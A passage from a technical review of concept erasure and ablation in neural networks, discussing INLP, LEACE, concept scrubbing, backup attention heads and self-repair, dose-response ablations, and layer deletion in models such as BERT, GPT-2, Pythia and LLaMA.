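| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Intact BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. The figure is high because BERT could see the words it was predicting.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that is present in BERT's last layer but not used to predict words. A linear classifier could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this information did not make word prediction less accurate. The probabilities that BERT gave to different words also barely changed, so there probably weren't many changed predictions that cancelled each other out. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries earlier in the network, they found that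 the middle layers did depend on this information somewhat.

Erasing coarse part-of-speech information, by contrast, did 28 points more damage than removing 264 random directions. This is good evidence that BERT's last layer uses part of speech or something closely correlated with it. As with BERT's outlier dimensions, though, the random control removes the same number of directions but doesn't match the size of the resulting change, which could account for some of the extra damage.

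The 87-point drop for grammatical roles is much weaker evidence than it appears, because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random already lowered accuracy to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that word prediction relies on grammatical roles, but the erasure lowered accuracy only 5 points more than the random control did. When the words were hidden, INLP's count reached 820 directions, more than BERT has dimensions, and accuracy fell to 4.7% with both the erasure and the control. LEACE could have hidden the 41 classes from linear classifiers by removing at most 40 directions.

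Elazar and colleagues also checked whether INLP had removed more than the intended property. They attached the correct label to each erased representation and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so erasing grammatical roles had also removed other information that word prediction needs. Adding the label and retraining improves even intact BERT by 3 to 4 points, so 97.3% is roughly a full recovery.

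As with single units in image classifiers, the damage varied widely between parts of speech. When BERT predicted hidden words, erasing coarse part of speech lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. After the erasure, BERT often replaced function words with content words, for instance "and" with "rotate". A language has few conjunctions, so knowing that the missing word is one narrows the choice far more than knowing that it is a noun.

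### Damage to other concepts

Erasing one concept can weaken another whose direction overlaps with it. Suppose the unit vectors u and v represent concepts A and B, and the cosine between them is 0.9. Projecting out v leaves the part of u perpendicular to v, which has length √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, so concept A loses more than half of its strength.

A different linear map could remove v and keep u intact, but *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves that any such map lengthens some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between u and v. At a cosine of 0.9, u consists of 0.9 times v plus 0.44 times a perpendicular direction s. Since the map sends v to zero, it has to rebuild all of u from the part along s by stretching that part by 1/0.44, or about 2.3. Any other signal along s grows by the same factor. At a cosine of 0.99 the factor is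 about 7, and at 1 or −1 no linear map can keep one concept and remove the other.

Their main experiments concern this impossible case. They trained small networks to compress 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct the features. They gave features A and B exactly opposite directions. The table shows averages over 30 networks.

| Intervention | AUROC for detecting B | Squared error on A |
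|---|---|---|
| none | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| train B's output towards zero, representation fixed | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both erasures hid B but more than doubled the error on A. Training B's output to be silent also hid B, and it did not harm A because the representation stayed the same. However, this training did not erase anything, since restoring a single constant in B's output to its earlier value brought the AUROC back to 0.820.

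When Samanta and colleagues also let the representation change during training, B's signal faded. Its length fell from 0.2 to 0.0025 even when they trained only the other 15 outputs, because B interferes with the reconstruction of features that share its space. Networks that learned their own directions also sometimes made A and B nearly opposite, in 5% of runs when the two occurred independently and in 48% when they never occurred together.

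Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, found similar damage after training a concept onto a single coordinate. They trained small networks to reconstruct colours, with a penalty that pulled red onto the first dimension. Zeroing that dimension's weights raised the squared error on red by 0.33, but it also raised the error on cyan, the opposite colour, by 0.34. When they added a second training penalty that pushed all colours away from the dimension to reserve it for red, zeroing the weights raised the error on red by 0.34 and left cyan unharmed. Both results come from the most selective of 60 training runs, or close to it, so they do not show the typical effect.

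In realistic data, concepts are often correlated with the task. Ravfogel and colleagues erased the distinction between African American and Standard American English from a network that classifies the sentiment of tweets, then retrained its last layer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 75% when both dialects were equally common among the positive tweets, but from 84% to 67% when 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African American English. Dialect alone predicts sentiment with 80% accuracy in data like these, so some of the larger drop was intended. But 67% is also lower than the 75% in balanced data, either because the erasure also removed some information about sentiment or because the network had learned less about sentiment when it could rely on dialect. A newer method, SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, hides a concept from linear classifiers while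 preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label.

### Sets of concepts that change a label

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for two kinds of minimal concept sets that determine an image classifier's label. Erasing a contrastive set changes the label, while keeping an abductive set preserves it even when every other concept is erased.

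The researchers take each concept's direction from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a shared space, by averaging the vectors of captions that mention the concept. They translate between CLIP's space and the classifier's with linear maps fitted to images. They then erase concepts from the representation just before the classifier's final stage, the head, and check whether the predicted label changes.

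With a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts, testing every set is impossible, so Canizales and colleagues use three partial searches:

- The simplest tests single concepts and pairs, up to 45,150 sets per image. It skips any pair that contains a concept already sufficient alone.
- Another uses the fact that an abductive set must share at least one concept with every contrastive set. Otherwise, erasing everything outside the abductive set would erase a whole contrastive set and change the label.
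- The last takes sets found on one image and tests them on other images with the same label.

All three assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. Canizales and colleagues report evidence for this assumption in their classifiers, but it fails in Khemais's network, where a larger erasure restored predictions that a smaller one had changed.

Sets of one or two concepts covered more images than sets of three or more, and ten or fewer sets were usually enough to cover every image in a group. For some pictures of ships, keeping only "harbour" preserved the label, and for some, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed it. The preference for small sets is partly built in, because one search stops at pairs and fewer images are likely to share a larger, more specific set. Coverage also does not measure how many concepts can be erased before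 a typical label changes.

The number of contrastive sets depends heavily on the erasure method. For correctly classified cars in a ResNet18, a search over single concepts and pairs found an average of 3.5 sets per image with an eraser that Canizales and colleagues designed and 259 with LEACE. Their eraser sets the representation's projection on each erased concept to zero and preserves its projection on all the others, which presumably limits damage to related concepts. LEACE is not constrained to preserve the other projections, so some of its extra sets may result from damage to related concepts rather than from the classifier's reliance on the erased ones.

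To erase a concept from an image's representation, their eraser subtracts a vector that does not depend on which other concepts are erased. The margin condition therefore applies if the head is a single linear layer. In that case, sorting the concepts by their contributions for each rival class would give the smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the label, without a search.

### Nonlinear traces

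Linear erasure is criticized mainly for leaving information that a nonlinear classifier can recover. After 35 rounds of INLP, when the linear classifier's accuracy was at chance, a small neural network could still recover the gender association of Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors with 85.0% accuracy. The same can happen after LEACE. If one class has values of 1 and −1 equally often on some dimension and the other is always 0, both classes average 0, but the absolute value separates them perfectly. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, so the later layers of an ordinary network could use this information.

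BERT's later layers seem able to recover a concept erased from an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, then trained linear classifiers to predict it from the layers that followed. When the input words were unmasked, accuracy was only about 6 to 13 points lower than without the erasure. The later layers had probably turned a nonlinear trace of part of speech back into a form that linear classifiers can use.

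Belrose and colleagues reply that networks seem to encode many features in linear subspaces, so nonlinear erasure may not be necessary. They also apply LEACE at each successive layer to erase the concept again if it reappears. Their reply is strongest at the last layer, where only a linear readout follows. A nonlinear trace of the concept there cannot make the classes' average scores differ, although it can still affect individual labels, as in the threshold example.

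A trace that a specially trained classifier can find may also be useless to the original network. The small neural network recovered gender from the word vectors, but another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance on them. In the networks where Samanta and colleagues let B's signal fade, a classifier built from decision trees still detected B with an AUROC of 0.72, while a linear one was close to guessing. Adding noise equal to 10% of the representation's original size reduced the tree-based classifier to guessing too. B's signal had faded through further training, not LEACE, so these results show only that a weak nonlinear signal can survive when a linear one has almost gone.

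Researchers can also fit the eraser to nonlinear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) follows the same cycle as INLP but trains a neural network in each round and uses its gradients to move each representation. Until such an eraser has removed the concept's nonlinear trace, an unchanged label after linear erasure in an early or middle layer could mean either that the network doesn't need the concept or that its later layers still use it.

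## How later layers respond to an erasure

A classifier's predicted label may stay the same after an erasure because the erased part contributed little, or because it contributed a lot and later layers compensated for its loss. Several studies of language models have tried to distinguish these cases, but most of them erased attention heads or whole layers instead of single dimensions.

### Total and direct effects

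The studies compare the total effect of an erasure with its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the output when all later layers run as usual on the altered representation. The direct effect is the change when every other part of the network keeps the output it had before the erasure. The direct effect is easy to compute in a transformer. If the experimenter fixes the scaling factor of the last normalisation step, the final scores are a linear function of the residual stream, so each component adds a separate amount to a token's score.

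Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but erasing the head lowers that score by only 0.2. The rest of the network must have made up the other 0.3. That 0.3 is the total compensation minus any harm done to later layers that relied on the head's output. If the compensation and the harm were equal, erasing the head would lower the score by the full 0.5.

### Compensation for erased layers and heads

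McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the total and direct effects of erasure in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an erasure can also disrupt later layers.

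Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the score that the model's top token had lost. When the researchers erased attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the token's score more than before, and several later MLPs lowered it less. The other attention layers hardly changed. The MLPs accounted for more of the compensation the deeper the erased layer was, and for almost all of it when layer 23 of 32 was erased.

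Dropout cannot be the only cause of this compensation, because DeepMind trained this model without it. The indirect-object research described below had suggested dropout as a possible cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that are robust to losing them, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that later parts of the network compensate when a single attention head is erased, on ordinary text and in several model families. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely, even for the same head. It replaced almost none of the head's contribution to the correct token's score on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where erasing a helpful head raised the score.

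Some of this compensation comes from normalisation. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so erasing it usually shortens the stream and reduces the factor to S′. If the head contributed d to a token's score, and nothing else responds, then

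change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × score − (S/S′) × d

For example, suppose a token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head contributes most, normalisation offsets an average of around 30% of the head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because some tokens gave extreme percentages, which they capped at 0 and 100.

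Rescaling restores the model's confidence but does not correct a label that the erasure has flipped, because it multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. This leaves their order unchanged, apart from the effect of constant terms in some models. Measuring compensation on a single score can therefore overstate how robust the prediction is.

MLP units that had been opposing the head are another source of compensation. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, erasing the head removes both contributions and the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few units often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 units in each MLP, the unit that compensated most for one head offset 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The units involved changed from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model,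 no unit was among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Both studies measured the score of one token, not its margin over a competing token, so they do not show how many predicted labels the compensation kept from changing.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In the indirect-object task, each sentence mentions two people and then repeats one name, like the earlier sentence about Mary and John. The margin is the score of the correct name, which is the one not repeated, minus the score of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues mapped the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. Three "name movers" copy the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads contribute more to the correct name when the name movers are missing.

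*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports what happens to the margin when an experimenter sets the three name movers to zero.

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact | Name movers erased |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model, including MLPs | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers had directly contributed 2.52 to the correct name's margin, but the margin fell by only 0.28 after the erasure, so the rest of the model made up about 89% of the loss. The backup heads supplied about half of this compensation by increasing their contribution by 1.11. The other half came from the remaining heads, which together had lowered the margin before the erasure and raised it afterward.

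Erasing all eleven heads together reduces the margin by 1.30, while the reductions from erasing each head alone sum to 0.67. The backups account for most of this gap. The reductions from erasing each backup alone sum to about 0.37 while the name movers are intact, but erasing the backups after the name movers reduces the margin by another 1.02. About half of the original margin remains with all eleven heads erased, so a sentence with a typical margin would keep its label.

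To test whether the backups' response protects the margin, the researchers erased the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups had increased their direct contribution, probably because other heads compensated in turn.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* finds backups by erasing each head once in the intact model and once with the name movers already erased, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a ranking by effect in the intact model. The search takes only two runs per head, but the experimenter must already know which heads to erase first. The method is also less convincing outside this example. In twelve tests on four kinds of heads, the growth in a head's effect had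 an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much the head compensated.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain backups by suggesting that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects the errors that remain in it. If an early head has already copied the name, no error remains for later heads to correct. In support of this, the backup heads began copying names when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But the explanation does not cover every head. For example, heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have backups.

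### Rankings that change with the direction of the test

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested heads on the same task in two directions. They ran the original sentence and overwrote a head's value with its value from an altered sentence, which measures how much the model loses without the original value. They also ran the altered sentence and restored the head's original value, which measures how much effect that value has without the rest of the original signal.

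The two tests rank heads differently. When the altered sentence contained three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated, the rank correlation between the tests was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. When the alteration only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92.

Restoring one of the name movers raised the margin by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Overwriting the same head in the original sentence lowered the margin by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop. Testing heads only by removing them would therefore greatly underestimate what this head can do.

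The restoring test has the opposite weakness. Nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 when the researchers overwrote them, but only one ranked that high when the researchers restored them. These nine heads affect the answer through later heads, which cannot use the restored signal when the rest of the sentence has no repeated name.

Three of the four "backup" heads that most resemble name movers contribute even in the intact model, so they are not backups in the strict sense. Their effect was about the same whether or not the researchers had overwritten the name movers. Another head fits the description better, since overwriting it lowered the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers. A fifth head lowered the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 without the name movers.

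The response of the rest of the network can also make an erasure more harmful. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of the model's 144 heads to the circuit for this task. Overwriting those 26 lowered the margin by 4.75, and overwriting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Overwriting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than overwriting the circuit alone, so the interaction between the circuit and the remainder is −2.52.

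The remaining heads shift the prediction towards the correct name while the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong one once the circuit is overwritten. Overwriting them as well raises the margin by about 1.08. On 860 of 1,000 sentences, overwriting every head did less damage than overwriting only the circuit.

### A fixed counterweight instead of a repair

Terms such as "backup" and "self-repair" suggest that a component switches on when another fails. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy circuit whose second part contributes nothing while the first has its normal value, and otherwise supplies the missing signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that real networks have no such switch, and that a later unit always responds in proportion to the earlier signal, even when the network is intact. An ordinary erasure compares only the intact and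 erased states, so it cannot distinguish a switch from a proportional response.

To measure the states in between, Ahmad and colleagues used true statements and false partners that differ in a single fact, and asked models whether each statement was true. Let a unit's value be a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m. Replacing a with another value v gives a dose of

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

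A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives the unit its partner's value.

On this scale, zeroing a unit may not remove its signal. Suppose the unit is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is the partner's signal at double strength. On the false statement the dose is +2, which doubles that statement's own signal. If the values were 2.2 and 1.8, the doses would be −10 and +10. The smaller the gap between a unit's two values relative to their distance from zero, the further zeroing pushes the unit outside its normal range.

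Replacing the unit's value with its average over a balanced set of statements gives a dose near 0 on average, but the doses for individual pairs can be far from 0. If the overall average is 2 and a pair has values of 2.7 and 2.3, the doses are −2.5 and +2.5.

The experiment covered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each one, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two MLP units that carried 53–57% of the model's effect on the true-or-false margin. They set these core units to a series of doses and measured how much various later units and directions contributed to the margin at each dose. If damage triggers a repair, the contributions should stay flat until some point and then rise. If the response is a fixed counterweight, they should follow a straight line:

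contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of the 81 later units and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 of these with negative slopes counterweights, because they support the correct answer more as the core's signal weakens. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 in the four models. Slope size also correlated with how closely the core's output weights matched the later units' input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), so at least part of the response can be predicted from the weights before any erasure.

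On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* provides independent evidence for the same pattern. Removing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the name movers' output increased the backup heads' output by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, almost the same amount at each step. A repair that began only after serious damage would not produce such even increases.

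This is good evidence against a switch, but the doses of ½ and −½ lie between those used to fit the lines. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the responses at these doses shows that the response is smooth but does not rule out other smooth curves. The straight line also stops applying past a dose of −1, where the response levels off, and zeroing can push a unit well past that point. The main experiment covers only one task, and the researchers selected the later units for their links to words such as "true" and "wrong".

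The larger problem is that a negative slope can describe two different situations. Suppose a core unit adds 1 to the margin.

- A later unit subtracts 0.7 in response. The core's net contribution is 0.3, and erasing the core lowers the margin by 0.3.
- A later unit adds 1 minus the core's signal, like the linear backup described earlier, so erasing the core changes nothing.

In both cases the later unit responds in proportion, with no switch. The small total effect correctly reflects the core's net contribution in the first case, but in the second it hides a unit that was producing the whole margin. Erasing the later unit after the core distinguishes the two cases, because this reduces the margin no further in the first case and by 1 in the second.

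By this test, GPT-2's backup heads resemble the second case, since erasing them after the name movers causes a further loss of 1.02. Ahmad and colleagues are probably right that compensation needs no mechanism for detecting damage, but backups can still be real, because a proportional response can replace a lost signal. In tests of whether a label is robust, the difference appears at the second erasure, when a network that relies on a backup is much more fragile than the first erasure suggested.

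### How much the replacement value matters

The dose scale helps to explain why different replacement values can lead to different conclusions. Rushing and Nanda compared resampled, mean and zero replacements for a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, using the tokens on which it contributed most. Erasing the head reduced the normalisation factor, and so amplified the remaining scores, on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been increasing that score. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero replacement or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

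The choice of replacement value also affects which heads look important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* first ranked heads by their individual effects, and a backup head outranked another head 60% of the time with zero, 69% with resampling and 75% with the mean. When it ranked heads by how much their effect grew after the loss of the name movers, the figures were 94%, 96% and 97%. A comparison between two states seems less sensitive to the replacement value, perhaps because some of the distortion is the same in both and cancels.

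The effects of zeroing and mean replacement can differ much more for single dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero was disastrous, while fixing them at their means did no harm. But in the CIFAR-10 networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, replacing activations with their means did more damage than zeroing them.

Resampling avoids values that never occur in practice, but its results depend on where the replacement values come from. McGrath and colleagues drew them from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between prompts, so a single draw is unreliable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that changing the type of altered sentence changed which heads ranked highest.

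Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. It therefore gives the lowest estimate of damage among these methods, and a large effect under it is stronger evidence that a component matters than the same effect under zeroing. But a single constant still changes that output by a different amount on each input, so it can remove the signal on one sentence and reverse it on another.

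Optimal ablation also makes a component with a good backup appear unimportant, because later layers can compensate while the experimenter searches for the best constant. Finding the backup requires a second erasure, whatever replacement value the experimenter uses for the first.

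## Erasing at several layers

Experiments on erasure across layers follow three designs. The first tries the same erasure at different depths, one layer per run, to find where it matters. The second erases the same direction at every layer in a single run, so that later layers cannot restore it. The third removes something different at each of several layers in the same run, usually the whole layer. Because the first design erases at only one layer per run, it cannot show whether a prediction would survive several erasures at once.

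### One depth at a time

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how deep in an image classifier an experimenter can still undo the effect of a misleading visual cue. They used two collections of pictures. In Waterbirds, the type of bird correlates with a land or water background, and in UrbanCars, the type of car correlates with both the background and an object near the car. For each picture they made a partner without the cue and ran both through a fine-tuned ResNet-50 or vision transformer. At one layer, they overwrote the representation at the cue's location with the partner's values and let the later layers run as usual. They then computed

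withdrawability = (s − s_l) / (s − s′)

where s is the original picture's score for its predicted class, s′ is the partner's score for that class, and s_l is the score after overwriting at layer l. Suppose the score is 10 with the cue and 6 without it. If overwriting lowers the score to 6.4, withdrawability is 0.9, and if it lowers the score only to 9.6, withdrawability is 0.1.

Wang and Lu repeated this at 17 points in the ResNet and 13 in the transformer. In 86–93% of cases, withdrawability fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three successive points, which they call lock-in. The median lock-in came 57–66% of the way through the network. In most cases, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread beyond the cue's location before withdrawability fell.

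A prediction may still depend on a cue even if a late erasure at the cue's location leaves the score unchanged. This is clearest in the last block of ResNet-50. After that block, the network averages over positions and applies a linear readout, so the positions' contributions to the score add exactly. A withdrawability of 0.2 there means that 80% of the cue's effect reaches the score from other positions. In the transformer, much of the effect may reach the score through the class token, an extra position that collects information from the whole picture and that Wang and Lu never overwrote.

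This experiment overwrites every dimension at some positions in one layer per run, rather than erasing a few dimensions in several layers. It measures the score of one class instead of the margin, so it does not show how many labels change. Wang and Lu kept only cases in which removing the cue lowered the score by at least 0.5, so their percentages describe cues that influence the classifier.

They also trained a module to reconstruct the cue-free values without the partner picture. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures was 6–9 points higher when they applied the module before lock-in than when they applied it afterwards. However, they trained the module only at layers before lock-in, which may account for part of the gap.

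When a concept is erased from one layer at a time, the choice of eraser can change which layer appears to matter most. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from single layers of BERT. With the LEACE eraser, the effect on word prediction was mild until layer 8 and largest at layer 11, near the output. With INLP, the effect was largest at layer 6, but INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17.

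Erasing the image cue worked best in early layers, while erasing part of speech with LEACE had its largest effect in late layers. These results are compatible. Overwriting one location fails once the cue's effect has spread to other locations, whereas LEACE erases the concept at every position but leaves nonlinear traces. Later layers could turn those traces back into a usable form, and an early erasure leaves more layers in which this could happen. Li and colleagues also erased in one layer at a time when they found that single hidden units matter less in higher layers.

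### The same direction at every layer

In a residual network, a later layer can restore a direction that an experimenter has erased. Each later block adds its output to the residual stream, and that output can point partly along the erased direction, as in the two-block network described earlier. To keep the direction erased, the experimenter must erase it again after each block.

Belrose and colleagues do this with a procedure called concept scrubbing:

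1. Fit LEACE to the input of the first layer and apply it.
2. Run the layer on its altered input to obtain the input of the next layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE eraser to that input, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each erasure changes the representations at all later layers, so erasers fitted to the intact network and applied together might fail to remove the concept. According to Belrose and colleagues, INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because it removes so many dimensions that applying it at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish.

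They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models in Meta's LLaMA family and EleutherAI's Pythia family. As a control, they projected out an equal number of random directions, using the same ones at every layer. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's overall frequency.

| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Part of speech scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
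|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct byte from 62% to 30%, while erasing random directions made no measurable difference. Belrose and colleagues consider this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

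Lost information cannot explain all of the damage. A baseline that uses only token frequencies, and none of the preceding text, has a loss of 2.66 on the Pythia data, yet three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse. At least part of their loss must come from decoder mismatch, in which later layers make poor use of altered inputs. An older eraser called SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models and raised their losses above the frequency-only baseline. Belrose and colleagues conclude that a study using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. LEACE probably overestimates this dependence too, though by less.

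The random control is also weak. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so erasing fewer than 20 random directions removes less than half a percent of the representation's squared length on average. The control had its largest effect in Pythia 160M, which has 768 dimensions, probably because the same number of directions is a larger share of its representation.

The eraser's placement is another reason to repeat the erasure here, besides restoration by later layers. Belrose and colleagues apply the eraser just after the normalisation step at the entrance to each block. This changes the block's input but not the residual stream, so the concept would still reach the next block unless it was erased there too. They did not test erasure at single layers in these seven models, so the results do not show how much damage came from repeating it. The comparison is clearer for BERT's outlier dimensions. Erasing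 them in only the first or last layer barely changed the loss, while erasing them in all 12 layers raised it a lot.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, projected one fixed direction out of all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. The experiment used 100 everyday requests with a slightly awkward premise, such as drafting a message with an unkind tone. Llama answered most of them but asked a clarifying question on 42. The direction was the average layer-40 representation of the requests that led to a question, minus the average for the others. Jalal-Kamali computed it from one half of the requests, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

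| Requests that led to a clarifying question | First half tested | Second half tested |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction erased at every layer | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction erased at every layer | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first test, the model stopped asking a question in response to 14 requests and started asking one in response to 2. In the second, it stopped for 18 and started for none. The directions fitted on the two halves of the data were similar, with a cosine of 0.82. The model still asked some questions, which suggests that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it, as Jalal-Kamali also concludes. A panel of AI models sorted the responses into types, so the "label" in this experiment is a type of response rather than a single next token. Erasing the random direction changed the wording of more than 80%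 of the responses without changing how often the model asked a question.

The random control is weak here too, because a random direction in 8,192 dimensions holds only about 0.01% of the squared length on average, while the fitted direction may hold much more. Jalal-Kamali also used the layer-40 direction throughout the network, although the same direction could have a different role in an early or late layer. Concept scrubbing avoids this problem by fitting a new eraser at each layer.

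Jalal-Kamali cites earlier work for the claim that later layers restore an erased direction, but did not test erasing the direction at only one layer. The experiment therefore shows that the behaviour depends heavily on this direction, but not that all 80 erasures were necessary.

### Deleting one whole layer

Deleting a block from a residual network zeroes everything the block adds to the residual stream, in every dimension and at every position. The stream's existing contents still reach later layers, so deleting a block is less drastic than zeroing a layer's whole representation, which would leave later layers with no information about the input.

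*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared a residual network with a VGG network, which has no residual stream, on CIFAR-10. Deleting any single layer of the 15-layer VGG network reduced accuracy to chance. The residual network had 54 blocks, and deleting one usually made no noticeable difference, although deleting a block that reduces the resolution of the feature maps lowered accuracy modestly. A residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

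Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. A signal can pass through each block or skip it, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes only the half of the paths that pass through it. A VGG network has a single path through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

The number of surviving paths doesn't predict the damage well, though. Deleting 10 of 54 blocks leaves about a thousandth of the paths (the paper's figure of a millionth is a mistake, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024), yet the error rate stayed around 20%. In a simple linear network where each block adds 2% of its input to the stream, deleting ten blocks lowers the output by only 18%, because long paths contribute very little.

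Short paths are also more likely to survive deletions. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks at random leaves intact 34% of the paths that pass through five blocks, but only 0.04% of those that pass through 27, the most common length. Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient during training flowed along relatively short paths, which suggests that the trained network's predictions also depend mostly on these paths.

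Transformers, which also have a residual stream, are similarly robust to deleting most single layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn and also swapped neighbouring layers in eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, using a million tokens. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. One of their measures was the share of positions at which the most likely next token stayed the same. If the range refers to that measure, a single intervention still changed between 5% and 28% of the predicted tokens. A layer can therefore seem dispensable when judged by average performance but still affect many individual predictions.

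Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in these models too, and left them spreading probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on a wrong one. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer works as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors, and that without it later layers receive input unlike what they were trained on. Moving the last layer was similarly harmful in Pythia but much less so in GPT-2. Models with more layers were more robust, but each of their layers also does a smaller share of the computation. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which might have added redundancy, but Lad and colleagues could not separate the effect of dropout from the effects of other differences between GPT-2 and Pythia.

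Later work finds some of the same exceptions. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, overwrote one layer of GPT-2 Medium with the weights of another. For 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, this barely changed the model's probabilities. The exception was the first two layers.

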